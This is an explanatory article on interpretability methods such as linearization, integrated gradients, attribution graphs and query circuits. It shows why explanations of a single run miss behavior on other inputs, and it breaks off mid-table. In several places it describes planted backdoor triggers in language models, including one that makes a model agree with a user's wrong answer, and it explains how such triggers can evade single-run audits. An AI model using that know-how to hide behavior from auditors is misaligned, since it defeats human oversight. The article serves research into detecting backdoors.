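# Explanations of a single run of a neural network and what they miss about behavior on other inputs

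## What does it mean for an explanation to hold at only one input?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. People design the training procedure, but the procedure sets the weights by correcting the network's errors on examples, and a finished network comes with no explanation of how it works. Interpretability researchers try to provide one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computation inside the network, from behavioral testing, which compares only inputs with outputs.

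In much of this work, a researcher runs the network on one input, records the intermediate numbers (the activations), and describes how they led to the output, usually as a list of contributions that add up to the result. Such a description is a local explanation, which is guaranteed to hold for that run at most. It may not hold for a counterfactual input, meaning one that nobody ran. This limit matters most when researchers are worried about behavior that appears only under rare conditions.

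### The operating point

Engineers had a version of this problem long before neural networks. The current through a transistor is not proportional to the voltage that controls it, and circuits with many such nonlinear components rarely have simple solutions. So engineers apply steady voltages that fix a resting state, called the operating point, and assume that the signal they care about (such as the faint voltage from a radio antenna) moves the circuit only slightly around it. Over that small range, the curve of current against voltage is close to its tangent. They can then replace the transistor with a linear model that has the same slope and solve the circuit with linear equations.

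A linear model of a transistor is accurate only near the operating point where it was made. At room temperature, a bipolar transistor carrying one milliamp has a current-voltage slope of about 0.04 amps per volt, and at two milliamps the slope doubles. When the transistor is off, the slope is almost zero. A linear model made in that state describes a circuit that doesn't amplify, which is accurate for small signals but can't predict what happens when someone turns the transistor on.

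In mathematical terms the stand-in is a first-order Taylor expansion. For a function f and a point a,

f(a + d) ≈ f(a) + ∇f(a)·d

where the gradient ∇f(a) lists the slopes of f at a, one for each input variable. Replacing f by the right-hand side is linearization. The two sides agree exactly at d = 0. For a smooth function of one variable, the error elsewhere is at most half the largest second derivative along the way, times d squared, so doubling the distance quadruples the bound. A function with a sharp bend has no such bound. Its error can be zero right up to the bend and grow quickly past it, and the gradient at a gives no warning.

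For a neural network, the operating point is a particular input together with all the internal activations it produces. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) rebuild a language model's computation on one prompt out of simpler parts to graph what influenced what. In a footnote, they compare the rebuilt model to a Taylor approximation because it agrees with the original near one point and diverges "as you move away".

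### Inside a transformer

Most of the networks at issue are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, word fragments or punctuation marks, and outputs a score for every token that could come next. For each position in the text it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which begins as a code for the token at that position. Every layer adds to the stream twice. First comes attention, which moves information between positions: each of several attention heads computes how much weight to give each earlier position and copies over a weighted mix of what is there. Then a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function σ to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Leaving out a rescaling step called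 normalization, one layer turns the stream h into

h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h′ + MLP(h′), where MLP(h′) = W₂σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂

Every component adds its output to the same stream, so the stream's final state equals the starting code plus all of those outputs. This is partly why so many explanations take the form of a sum. But each term still depends nonlinearly on earlier terms.

Single MLP neurons are poor units of explanation because one neuron may respond strongly to several unrelated topics. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the activations, or learned units, that represent something recognizable, such as the state of Texas. A circuit is a subset of the network's components or features, along with the connections between them, that researchers consider responsible for a behavior. Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits that explain one query from circuits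 that explain a capability across a dataset of queries. A dataset covers more than one query, but only the inputs that someone thought to include.

### Linear within a region

In the original transformer, σ is ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes its graph as a hinge, straight on each side of a threshold. These hinges make the small-signal idea exact in a network built only from matrix multiplications, added constants and ReLUs.

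Take a network with one hidden layer, choose an input x, and note which units are on (positive) and which are off. The output is

W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. As long as no unit switches, D stays the same and the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant, with slope W₂DW₁. Deeper networks have one such matrix per layer. The space of inputs therefore breaks up into regions, one for each pattern of active units, which *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) describes as convex polytopes, shapes with flat sides and no dents. The borders lie where some unit's input crosses zero. Crossing one usually changes the linear function, though *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) notes exceptions: if a whole layer is off on both sides, neighboring regions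 can share the same function.

The linearization is exact inside a region. It doesn't capture what the network does past the border because the zeros in D remove the weights of every unit that is off. The slope is therefore the same whether such a unit, once on, would do nothing or would outweigh the rest of the output.

Real transformers fit this picture only roughly, because attention and normalization are also nonlinear and many current models use smooth alternatives to ReLU. *Transformer Field Theory* (2026) reports a test of how much linearity remains. The experimenters shifted a transformer's internal state by increasing amounts in a fixed direction, and the response was linear only within a bounded range.

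### An example in two variables

One ReLU unit is enough to show the difficulty. Consider

f(x, t) = x + 10·max(0, t − 0.9)

where x is the ordinary content of an input and t, between 0 and 1, is the strength of some unusual cue. The unit stays off until t passes 0.9.

At (0.5, 0) the output is 0.5 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the linear account of f is x. It predicts 0.5 at (0.5, 1), where the true value is 1.5. At (0.5, 1) the gradient is (1, 10), so the linear account is x + 10t − 9. It predicts −8.5 at (0.5, 0), where the true value is 0.5.

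| | Formula | Value at (0.5, 0) | Value at (0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True function | x + 10·max(0, t − 0.9) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Linearized at (0.5, 0) | x | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Linearized at (0.5, 1) | x + 10t − 9 | −8.5 | 1.5 |

Each account is exact at its own input and wrong about the other. At (0.5, 0), the cue looks irrelevant, and measuring the gradient more carefully would not help, because the slope in t is exactly zero everywhere below 0.9. At (0.5, 1), the cue looks ten times as influential as x, which is correct for small changes there. But the linear account leaves out the threshold, so extending its slope of 10 down to t = 0 subtracts 10 from the output, when the unit had added only 1.

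Anyone holding the formula can see the 10 and the 0.9 without running anything, which is the attraction of reading a network's weights directly.

### Three kinds of what-if

People who use local explanations tend to run together three questions about things that did not happen.

Researchers can measure what the network would do on the same input without a certain component, either by ablation, which removes the component's activation, or by patching, which replaces it with another value. They make the change in the real network, so they need no linear approximation, but the measurement still covers only one input. Deleting the ReLU unit from f at (0.5, 1) lowers the output from 1.5 to 0.5, while deleting it at (0.5, 0) changes nothing. A researcher who tried only (0.5, 0) could correctly report that the unit has no effect there, but might easily conclude that it has no function at all.

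The gradient is the right tool for asking what the network would do on a slightly different input, provided that the change stays within the linear range. With text, a slight change is hard to define, because no token lies halfway between two words. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) replaced a single word with a dictionary synonym and compared the twenty most active features before and after, across five model families. Of all the features that appeared on either list, an average of 37% to 79% appeared on both, depending on the model and the kind of feature. Ladner and Althoff treated the swap as an attack, so these figures describe bad cases more than typical ones. Single-synonym swaps also changed the language model's next-token prediction 21% of the time, so some of the change in the features may reflect a real change in what the model was doing.

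One run can show that a network does a certain thing on at least one input, but no number of ordinary runs can show that it never does, unless something rules out the untested inputs. Barez and colleagues make the same point about behavioral tests, which can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. They list verifying absence among the main reasons to look inside a model, but concede in the same survey that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete.

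Changing a component of a model differs from changing its input, even when both changes produce the same output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered Austin, and their analysis traced the answer through features for Texas. When they kept the same sentence but suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, the model answered Sacramento. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" also leads to Sacramento, but in a new run with its own operating point. The feature swap is good evidence that the Texas step helped produce the answer in the Dallas run. However, the researchers first had to analyze the Oakland sentence to know which features to switch on, because an explanation of the Dallas run covers only the features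 that were active in it.

### Triggers, backdoors and dormant mechanisms

A trigger is a property of the input that switches on a behavior otherwise absent. If someone planted the behavior, it is called a backdoor. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a simple example. Suppose someone trains a small model to answer "What is the capital of Peru?" with Lima, even when the user suggests Quito. In a fraction of the training examples, they put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front and change the target answer to agree with the user. The trained model corrects mistaken users unless the phrase appears, in which case it agrees with whatever they suggested. A well-made backdoor does not change accuracy on ordinary questions, so ordinary use does not reveal it. The owner has no realistic chance of guessing the phrase either, because it is four tokens long and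 the vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows nearly six quintillion phrases of that length.

In the two-variable example, t is the trigger once it passes 0.9. The function f has a backdoor only if someone put the second term there on purpose, but the arithmetic would be the same either way.

A backdoor can also be benign. The developers of Gaperon-8B, an open language model, trained it to switch its output from English to French when the input contains a certain three-word Latin phrase. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* that the phrase works 98.9% of the time.

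It is normal for a mechanism in a neural network to act on only some inputs. If "Aunt Sally" appears earlier in a text, a language model tends to follow the next "Aunt" with "Sally", using attention heads that find the earlier occurrence and copy what came after it. In a text with no repetition, those heads have nothing to copy. Ameisen and colleagues describe another case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for well-known people, such as Michael Jordan, suppress features for being unable to answer, while an unfamiliar name like Michael Batkin leaves them active.

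A dormant mechanism is a part of the network that contributes nothing to the output on the inputs examined but would on others. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) reports a close match in Meta's Llama 2-7B. Zeroing out head 25 in layer 16 made the model's predictions significantly worse on GitHub code but hardly affected them on Wikipedia articles, so testing the head on encyclopedia text alone would have missed its importance for code.

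Many parts of a network are inactive on any given input. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) selected attention heads to zero out separately for each input. Across 14 models, they could zero out more than 12% of heads on average while keeping accuracy on a standard knowledge test within one percentage point of the original. A far higher proportion of features are inactive, partly because training encourages it. The largest feature set that Ameisen and colleagues built for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. If an auditor treated every inactive part as suspect, nearly every feature would be suspect.

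A backdoor can also use parts of the network that are active on ordinary inputs. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared the ten attention heads most involved in processing the planted language-switching triggers in Gaperon models with the ten most involved in ordinary control of the output language. Their overlap scores imply that the two groups share three to six heads, depending on the model, and they conclude that the triggers co-opt existing circuits instead of forming new ones. That may be a little strong, since at least four of the ten heads differ. Still, the shared heads are active on ordinary text, so an explanation of a single run on such text could well include them. It would show what they ordinarily do, but not what they do when the Latin trigger phrase is present.

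## How do current methods turn one run into a linear description?

Transformers contain nonlinear steps, so researchers get a linear explanation of one run by holding some of the network's quantities constant at the values they took in that run. The methods differ mainly in which quantities they hold constant, and that choice largely determines what the explanation leaves out.

### Scores for the parts of an input

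The oldest of these methods ignore the inside of the network and score only its input. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this feature attribution: measuring how much each piece of an input, such as a pixel or a token, affects the output. ("Feature" here means a piece of the input, not a learned unit inside the network.)

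The simplest method is gradient times input, which multiplies each input value by the slope of the output with respect to it. For the two-variable function from earlier, f(x, t) = x + 10·max(0, t − 0.9), the scores at the point (0.5, 1) are 0.5 for x and 10 for t. They add up to 10.5, but the output is 1.5. The total is too high because the method, like the linear account at that point, ignores the threshold.

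Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan and two colleagues introduced in 2017, uses an average slope instead. The user picks a baseline input x′, and the method averages the slopes along the straight line from x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line)

The scores then always sum to f(x) − f(x′). Along the line from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), the slope in t is zero for the first nine-tenths and 10 for the last tenth, so its average is 1, the same amount the ReLU unit added.

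| Method | Input explained | Score of x | Score of t | Sum of scores | Correct sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 1) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The last two rows explain the same ordinary input with different baselines. With a baseline of (0, 0), the cue t gets a score of zero because t stays at 0 along the whole line. With a baseline that contains the cue, t gets a score of −1. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, warns that the choice of baseline can change the scores dramatically. The baselines it lists for language models include zero embeddings, padding tokens and random text, which would contain a particular trigger phrase only by chance.

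LIME, from 2016, doesn't need gradients. To explain a classifier's output for a text, it deletes random words, runs the classifier on each altered version, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. Because LIME uses the classifier's real outputs on a range of inputs, it can detect a threshold that a gradient would miss. But it only deletes words, so no altered version contains a phrase that was absent from the original text.

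### Estimating an ablation from a gradient

The same arithmetic works on activations inside the network, where it substitutes for patching and takes less computation. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which treats a language model as a network of attention heads and MLPs, with a connection wherever one component's output feeds into a later one. To score a connection e on a query, the procedure replaces the value it carries with a value e′ from a corrupted version of the query without the key cue. The score is the resulting change in a performance measure L, such as the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers.

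Measuring this directly takes two runs of the model per connection. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model by current standards, has 386,713 connections. Attribution patching therefore estimates the change from the gradient:

L(with e′) − L(with e) ≈ (e′ − e)·∇ₑL

A single backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients in training, gives ∇ₑL for every connection at once. The estimate is a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the slope of L as constant while e changes to e′.

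In the two-variable function, the estimate happens to be exact. At (0.5, 1) the ReLU unit has an activation of 0.1 and the output rises by 10 per unit of activation, so the predicted effect of deleting the unit is −1, which is the true effect. In a real network, more nonlinear layers lie between the unit and the output, so the estimate can be wrong. Suppose a connection helps an attention head put 99.9% of its weight on one token. Small changes to the connection barely change that weight, so the gradient is close to zero, even if removing the connection would shift the weight to other tokens.

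A common fix is to average the gradient over several points between the corrupted and original queries, which is integrated gradients again. This does not account for combined effects because, as Wu and Barez point out, the effect of corrupting two connections together is generally not the sum of their separate effects. The researcher also has to write the corrupted query, which means deciding in advance which contrast to explain.

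### An exact linear map for one prompt

It is possible to avoid approximation altogether, at least for the prompt in question. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, starts from the fact that each nonlinear step in many open models has the form A(x)·x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input. The matrix D of ones and zeros, which recorded the active units of a ReLU network, is a simple example. If A(x) stays at the value it took in one run, the step becomes linear. Golden does this in three places:

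- Normalization divides a vector by a measure of its size. Golden freezes the divisor.
- Many current models use activation functions such as Swish, which is z·sigmoid(βz). Golden freezes the sigmoid factor and leaves z free.
- Golden freezes the weights that each attention head gives to earlier positions. The values it mixes are already linear in the head's input.

Provided that the model's linear layers add no constants, everything left is matrix multiplication, and the whole network collapses into one matrix per input token:

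y = J₀x₀ + J₁x₁ + … + Jₖxₖ

Here xᵢ is the code for token i and y is the vector the model uses to predict the next token. Golden tested this on models with up to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The matrices reproduced y with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, which is little more than rounding error.

The model's ordinary gradient, multiplied by the input in the same way, gave results far from the true output. Normalization shows why, because doubling a vector also doubles the divisor and leaves the normalized vector unchanged. The normalized vector's slope in the direction of the original vector is therefore zero, so gradient times input gives zero for a step whose output is not zero. Holding the divisor constant gives the correct output, but only by ignoring how the divisor would change with the input.

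Golden's map has the right value at the operating point but, in general, the wrong slope, so it isn't a linearization in the Taylor sense. For Swish with β = 1 at z = 1, the output is 0.731. The frozen version has a slope of 0.731, while the true slope is 0.928. At z = 1.1, the true output is 0.825; the tangent predicts 0.824 and the frozen version 0.804. An explanation can therefore match the output to thirteen decimal places on its own prompt and still be less accurate than an ordinary gradient on nearby inputs.

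Golden writes that the map is accurate only at the "specific operating point" and that the matrices would be extremely different a short distance away. Golden adds that nearby points matter less for language models because their real inputs never fall between tokens. This is a fair answer to concerns about tiny perturbations, but it also means that even the nearest different prompt is some distance away.

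Each of these matrices has only a few dominant directions, which Golden translates back into words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the directions in the later layers of Qwen 3 14B correspond to words like "bridge", "highway" and "exit". In a pilot test, Golden took a matrix computed for "The Golden Gate" and blended its output into a middle layer of Qwen 3 8B as the model continued "Here is a painting of the". The model then wrote about the Golden Gate Bridge. This suggests the matrix encodes something meaningful, though a matrix with so few dominant output directions would probably push almost any input toward those directions.

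### From transcoders to a replacement model

Golden's matrices have thousands of rows and columns, and they omit the intermediate steps that a person would want to read. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen and colleagues, describes the most elaborate single-run method, which keeps those steps and expresses them in recognizable units.

They begin by training a cross-layer transcoder, a large set of features that imitates the model's MLPs. The features of layer ℓ read the residual stream xˡ at that layer, and their activations are

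aˡ = JumpReLU(W_enc xˡ)

where JumpReLU sets every number below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest alone. Each feature can write to its own layer and all later ones, so the imitation of the MLP output at layer ℓ adds up contributions from every layer so far:

ŷˡ = W_dec(1→ℓ) a¹ + W_dec(2→ℓ) a² + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) aˡ

Training pushes ŷˡ toward the real MLP output yˡ, with a penalty that keeps most features at zero on any given token. The largest transcoder on an 18-layer research model still had a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%, and the error on Claude 3.5 Haiku was 21.7%.

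Letting features write to many layers makes explanations shorter. Models often amplify the same concept at layer after layer, and transcoders trained separately for each layer need a new feature each time. On one analogy about capital cities, the average path from input to output took 3.7 steps with separate transcoders and 2.3 with cross-layer transcoders. The shorter paths are somewhat less accurate because the model does take the extra steps.

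Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLPs with the features and call the result the replacement model. They ran it on varied prompts and checked whether its most likely next token matched the original model's. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the two matched about 50% of the time. The prompts were somewhat harder than average, because the researchers kept only those on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident. Even so, a replacement model that disagrees with the original on half of them can't serve as an explanation of it. Small errors in early layers also grow as later layers build on them.

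For each prompt, the researchers build a corrected version of the replacement model, called the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record its internal values. In the replacement model, they fix the attention patterns and normalization divisors at their recorded values and add the transcoder's error, yˡ − ŷˡ, as a constant at every layer and token position. All activations and outputs then match the original model's exactly on that prompt.

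The match doesn't measure how good the transcoder is. If every feature were stuck at zero, the error terms would equal the full MLP outputs, and the local replacement model would still reproduce the run perfectly while explaining none of it. The error terms are also constants from one run, so they would be wrong on another prompt, where the transcoder would make different errors.

### The attribution graph

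Once attention and normalization are frozen, the only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds. The input to each feature, before its threshold applies, is a plain sum over earlier nodes. Ameisen and colleagues draw this as a graph. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms, and the scores of likely next tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target t has the value

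A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of the source and w is the strength of the connection. To find w, the researchers take the vector that s writes, follow it along every linear route to t, and measure how well the result lines up with the vector that t reads. Some routes run straight along the residual stream and depend only on fixed weights, called virtual weights. Others pass through attention heads, and their strength depends on where the heads attended in this run.

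Suppose three nodes feed a target feature with a threshold of 1: a feature with activation 4 and connection strength 0.5, a feature with activation 3 and connection strength −0.2, and an error term that contributes 0.4. The edges are 2, −0.6 and 0.4, so the target receives 1.8 and is active. Suppose another feature also connects to the target, with a connection strength of 50 but an activation of 0. Its edge is zero, so the graph omits it by default. The omission is correct for this prompt, but it hides the connection from the reader.

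The edges are exact in the frozen model, but they are estimates of what would happen in the real one, where changing a feature could also change the attention patterns. Papers word this differently. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) calls the edge values exact, conditional on the attention patterns and normalization divisors. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) describes them as first-order estimates.

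For example, Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The resulting graph has three main paths, which start from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path leads to features for writing that word's first letter, and then to features for writing "DAG". People described each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, and they grouped similar features by hand. The researchers also tested the graph by suppressing features in the original model, and the results broadly agreed with it.

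Few graphs are readable before someone cuts them down, since even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The pruning procedure ignores the signs of the edges and rescales those entering each node so that they add up to 1. If A now stands for the matrix of rescaled edges, then

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

gives the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length. By default, the researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically removes nine out of ten nodes and all but one in 500 edges.

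How much of a graph a fixed cutoff prunes depends on how influence is spread across its features. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies attribution graphs to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Its graphs for text-processing features were smaller than those for image-processing features before pruning but larger afterward, because their influence was spread over more features.

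Long texts are harder still, because the number of nodes grows with every token. Der and colleagues average the model's activations over a whole turn of a conversation and find features in the average, so that a turn has one set of features instead of one per token. This makes the graph much smaller but removes detail that belongs to single tokens, such as a short trigger phrase in a long message.

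### How much of the run does the graph account for?

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so any path that leads back to one stops there without an explanation. Ameisen and colleagues measure how often this happens with two scores. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens instead of errors, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced along whole paths back to the input tokens.

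The replacement score is stricter because losses accumulate along a path. For example, the output might depend on feature B, B on feature A, and A on a token. If errors supply 20% of the input at each of these three steps, the completeness score is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8³, or about 0.51.

For a prompt in the style of a patent office notice ("Examiner interviews are available via", completed with "telephone"), the cross-layer transcoder's graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, so nearly two-fifths of the influence still came from error nodes. With separate transcoders for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. These figures are from before pruning, which lowers completeness further. In a graph for another acronym, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.70 with the 55 nodes kept by the default setting.

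Ameisen and colleagues do not claim that a graph holds beyond its prompt, as their comparison with a Taylor approximation implies. They say the field's goal is a description whose units and connections are valid on every input, and that their own work falls short by "only offering a locally valid attribution graph". Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced free software for making the graphs, claims that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's internal steps.

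Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have replicated and extended the method, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, hosts their work. Hanna and Ameisen used the graphs to study five Qwen 3 models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. They found, for instance, that the largest model writes "an" after "Someone who handles financial records is" partly because features for "accountant" are already active.

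### What frozen attention hides

In the acronym graph, the word "National" has almost no influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word matters mainly by affecting which positions attention heads attend to, which the graph leaves out by design. The graph includes the information a head moves from one position to another, but not why the head attended to the first position.

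Sometimes the reason the attention heads attended to a particular token is most of the explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from features on the earlier "Sally" to the output, so it shows only that the model wrote "Sally" because the word appeared earlier. It does not show that the heads attended to that word because it came after an earlier "Aunt". Researchers had worked out this copying mechanism years before with other methods.

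The same problem is more serious for a multiple-choice question. The researchers asked in what year World War II ended and offered 1776 as option A, 1945 as B and 1865 as C. The model chose B. According to the graph, it did so because of features on the letter B in the question. The graph omits how the model knew that 1945 was correct, which is the only difficult part of the task. The researchers searched by hand and found three features that seem to mark correct answers, and intervening on them showed that they were crucial. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts like these.

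The standard tools share this limitation. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) warn in *circuit-tracer*, the paper that describes the free software, that the graphs often miss features relevant to attention. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) studies errors that language models make when they answer from documents supplied with the question, and it takes its edges from a "locally linearized replacement model". If attention is frozen there in the usual way, the edges can show which passages contributed to the answer, but not why the model attended to them.

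### What error nodes hide

The other kind of failure comes from the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write an office macro that searches for passwords, using a prompt whose key words were scrambled and erratically capitalized. The model refused, and features related to refusal were active just before its reply. The researchers could not trace what had activated those features, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

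They think this is unsurprising. The transcoder learned its features from ordinary text, so it does worst on text unlike anything in its training data. Unfortunately, people investigating a model most need explanations of its behavior on strange text. If a nonsense phrase triggered a backdoor, the phrase could end up in the error nodes for the same reason, and even a graph of that run might not show what triggered the backdoor.

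### Putting attention back

Four months later, much of the same team published a partial remedy for the attention problem. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use the fact that an attention score is simple until the head compares it with the scores of other positions. For a head at position q deciding how much to look at position k, the score is

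score(q, k) = x_q · W_QK x_k

where x_q and x_k are the residual streams at the two positions and W_QK is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. If each stream is a sum of features with activations aᵢ and directions vᵢ, plus a constant and an error, the score expands into terms of the form

aᵢ aⱼ (vᵢ · W_QK vⱼ)

with one term for each pair of features. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs made the head look where it did. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributed to each edge of the graph, so a reader can go from an edge to the heads behind it, and from there to the pairs of features.

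This works well on "Aunt Sally". On the second "Aunt", the heads that copy "Sally" attend to it partly because it is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. The token "Sally" carries a feature for such names because other heads earlier attended from it to the title before it. When the researchers removed that feature from what the copying heads could match on, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads, possibly because other heads take over when one stops attending.

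For the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads respond to features that mark an answer as correct. Weakening those features on option B and adding them to A or C changed which option the model picked. But the researchers could not fully trace how the model recognized 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

The older graphs could miss what makes a model give opposite answers to similar questions. For example, the model answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. Many of the features feeding the two answers were similar, and the differences between them did not explain why the answers were opposite. The heads that carried the information clearly differed. One set attends to "banana" when the color fits, and another attends to it when the color doesn't. A graph that adds up all the heads and freezes their attention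 can't show this difference.

The new method explains attention but gives up some of what transcoders achieved for the MLPs. The number of routes through chains of heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so Kamath and colleagues needed edges that cross only one layer at a time. To get them, they used sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders. Sparse autoencoders find features in the residual stream itself and do not replace the MLPs, so edges that pass through an MLP depend on its slope in that particular run. They acknowledge that these edges are no longer linear as they were before and may be highly "local" to the prompt.

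The method also doesn't automatically find the features that kept a head from attending elsewhere, which matter because a head's attention to a position depends on how that position's score compares with all the others. The explanation still covers only one prompt. Each term in the expanded score is multiplied by the activations of two features, so it is zero if either is inactive. A head could have a very strong tendency to attend to some trigger phrase, but that tendency would not appear in the list for a prompt without the phrase.

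### Circuits inside the model itself

Researchers have to train transcoders and sparse autoencoders as separate models. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for a 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,844 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. Wu and Barez object to the amount of computation and to explaining a model through a substitute that may not work the same way. They instead look for query circuits, small sets of the model's own connections that are enough to reproduce its answer to one query.

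They score the connections with the averaged form of attribution patching and keep the highest-scoring ones. Then they check how closely the circuit's performance on the query matches the full model's:

faithfulness = 1 − min( |L(model) − L(circuit)| / |L(model) − L(model on corrupted query)|, 1 )

A score of 1 means that the circuit performs exactly as the model does. A score of 0 means that the circuit's performance differs from the model's by at least as much as the model's own performance would change if the query were corrupted. An older measure was not limited to this range, and its values on three multiple-choice questions ranged from −1.57 to 2.15.

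Using gradients from a single query to select connections worked poorly at first, even for explaining that same query. On a simple name-completion task with GPT-2 Small, circuits of 1,000 connections built from single queries recovered less than half of the model's performance on average, while one circuit of the same size built from scores averaged over many queries recovered about 65%. Wu and Barez attribute the gap partly to noise in the gradients. A connection that carries nothing relevant can still have a sizable gradient on one input, and averaging over many inputs reduces this noise.

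One method is to write nine paraphrases of the query, build a circuit from each of the ten versions, and keep the circuit that best reproduces the model's performance on the original. In a test with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, circuits of 5,000 connections, 1.3% of the total, reached an average faithfulness of 0.6. Without paraphrases, it took about 200,000 connections, more than half of the total, to do as well.

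Choosing the best of ten makes a high score easier to reach, and a circuit could score well by luck without containing the steps the model used. Wu and Barez offer some evidence against this. For one query on the name-completion task, all the 500-connection circuits they compared shared 66 connections. They also took 32 sentences on which GPT-2 Small showed a strong gender bias and switched off the gender-related features found in each circuit. This reduced the bias, measured in the model's raw output scores, by an average of 0.81 for the best-scoring circuits and 0.23 for the worst. The circuit score therefore seems to reflect steps the model used, at least in a small model.

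Because a query circuit consists of the model's own parts, it has no error nodes and doesn't require freezing attention. The query, its corrupted version and the measure of performance stay fixed. A connection that carries the same value for both versions gets a score of zero, however important it would be for another query. If neither version contains the trigger, the method has no basis for including the parts of the model that respond only to the trigger.

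## How far from the explained input does the description stay true?

People who want an explanation of one run often want to know what the model would do on similar inputs. A rejected loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would have changed the decision. A doctor may want to know whether a diagnostic model would still report a disease if the X-ray had no watermark. Local explanations aren't guaranteed to hold for these nearby inputs, but they might still be accurate enough to be useful.

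### One score, opposite behaviors

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some of the most popular methods for scoring inputs can't answer such questions reliably. Their proof covers any method with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its average output on a baseline.
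- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input variable, then each variable gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. SHAP scores a variable by switching it from a baseline value to its real value and averaging the change in output over different subsets of the other variables already set to their real values.

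The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighborhood the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models is flexible enough to combine a given behavior inside the neighborhood with simple straight-line behavior outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption. Under these assumptions, for any behavior near the input and any score, some model in the class has both.

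One variable is enough to show why. Suppose the input is 1 and the baseline is 0. Completeness then fixes the score at f(1) − f(0), whatever the function does in between. Here are two models, each made of straight lines between the points in the table:

| | Output at 0 | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Slope at 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
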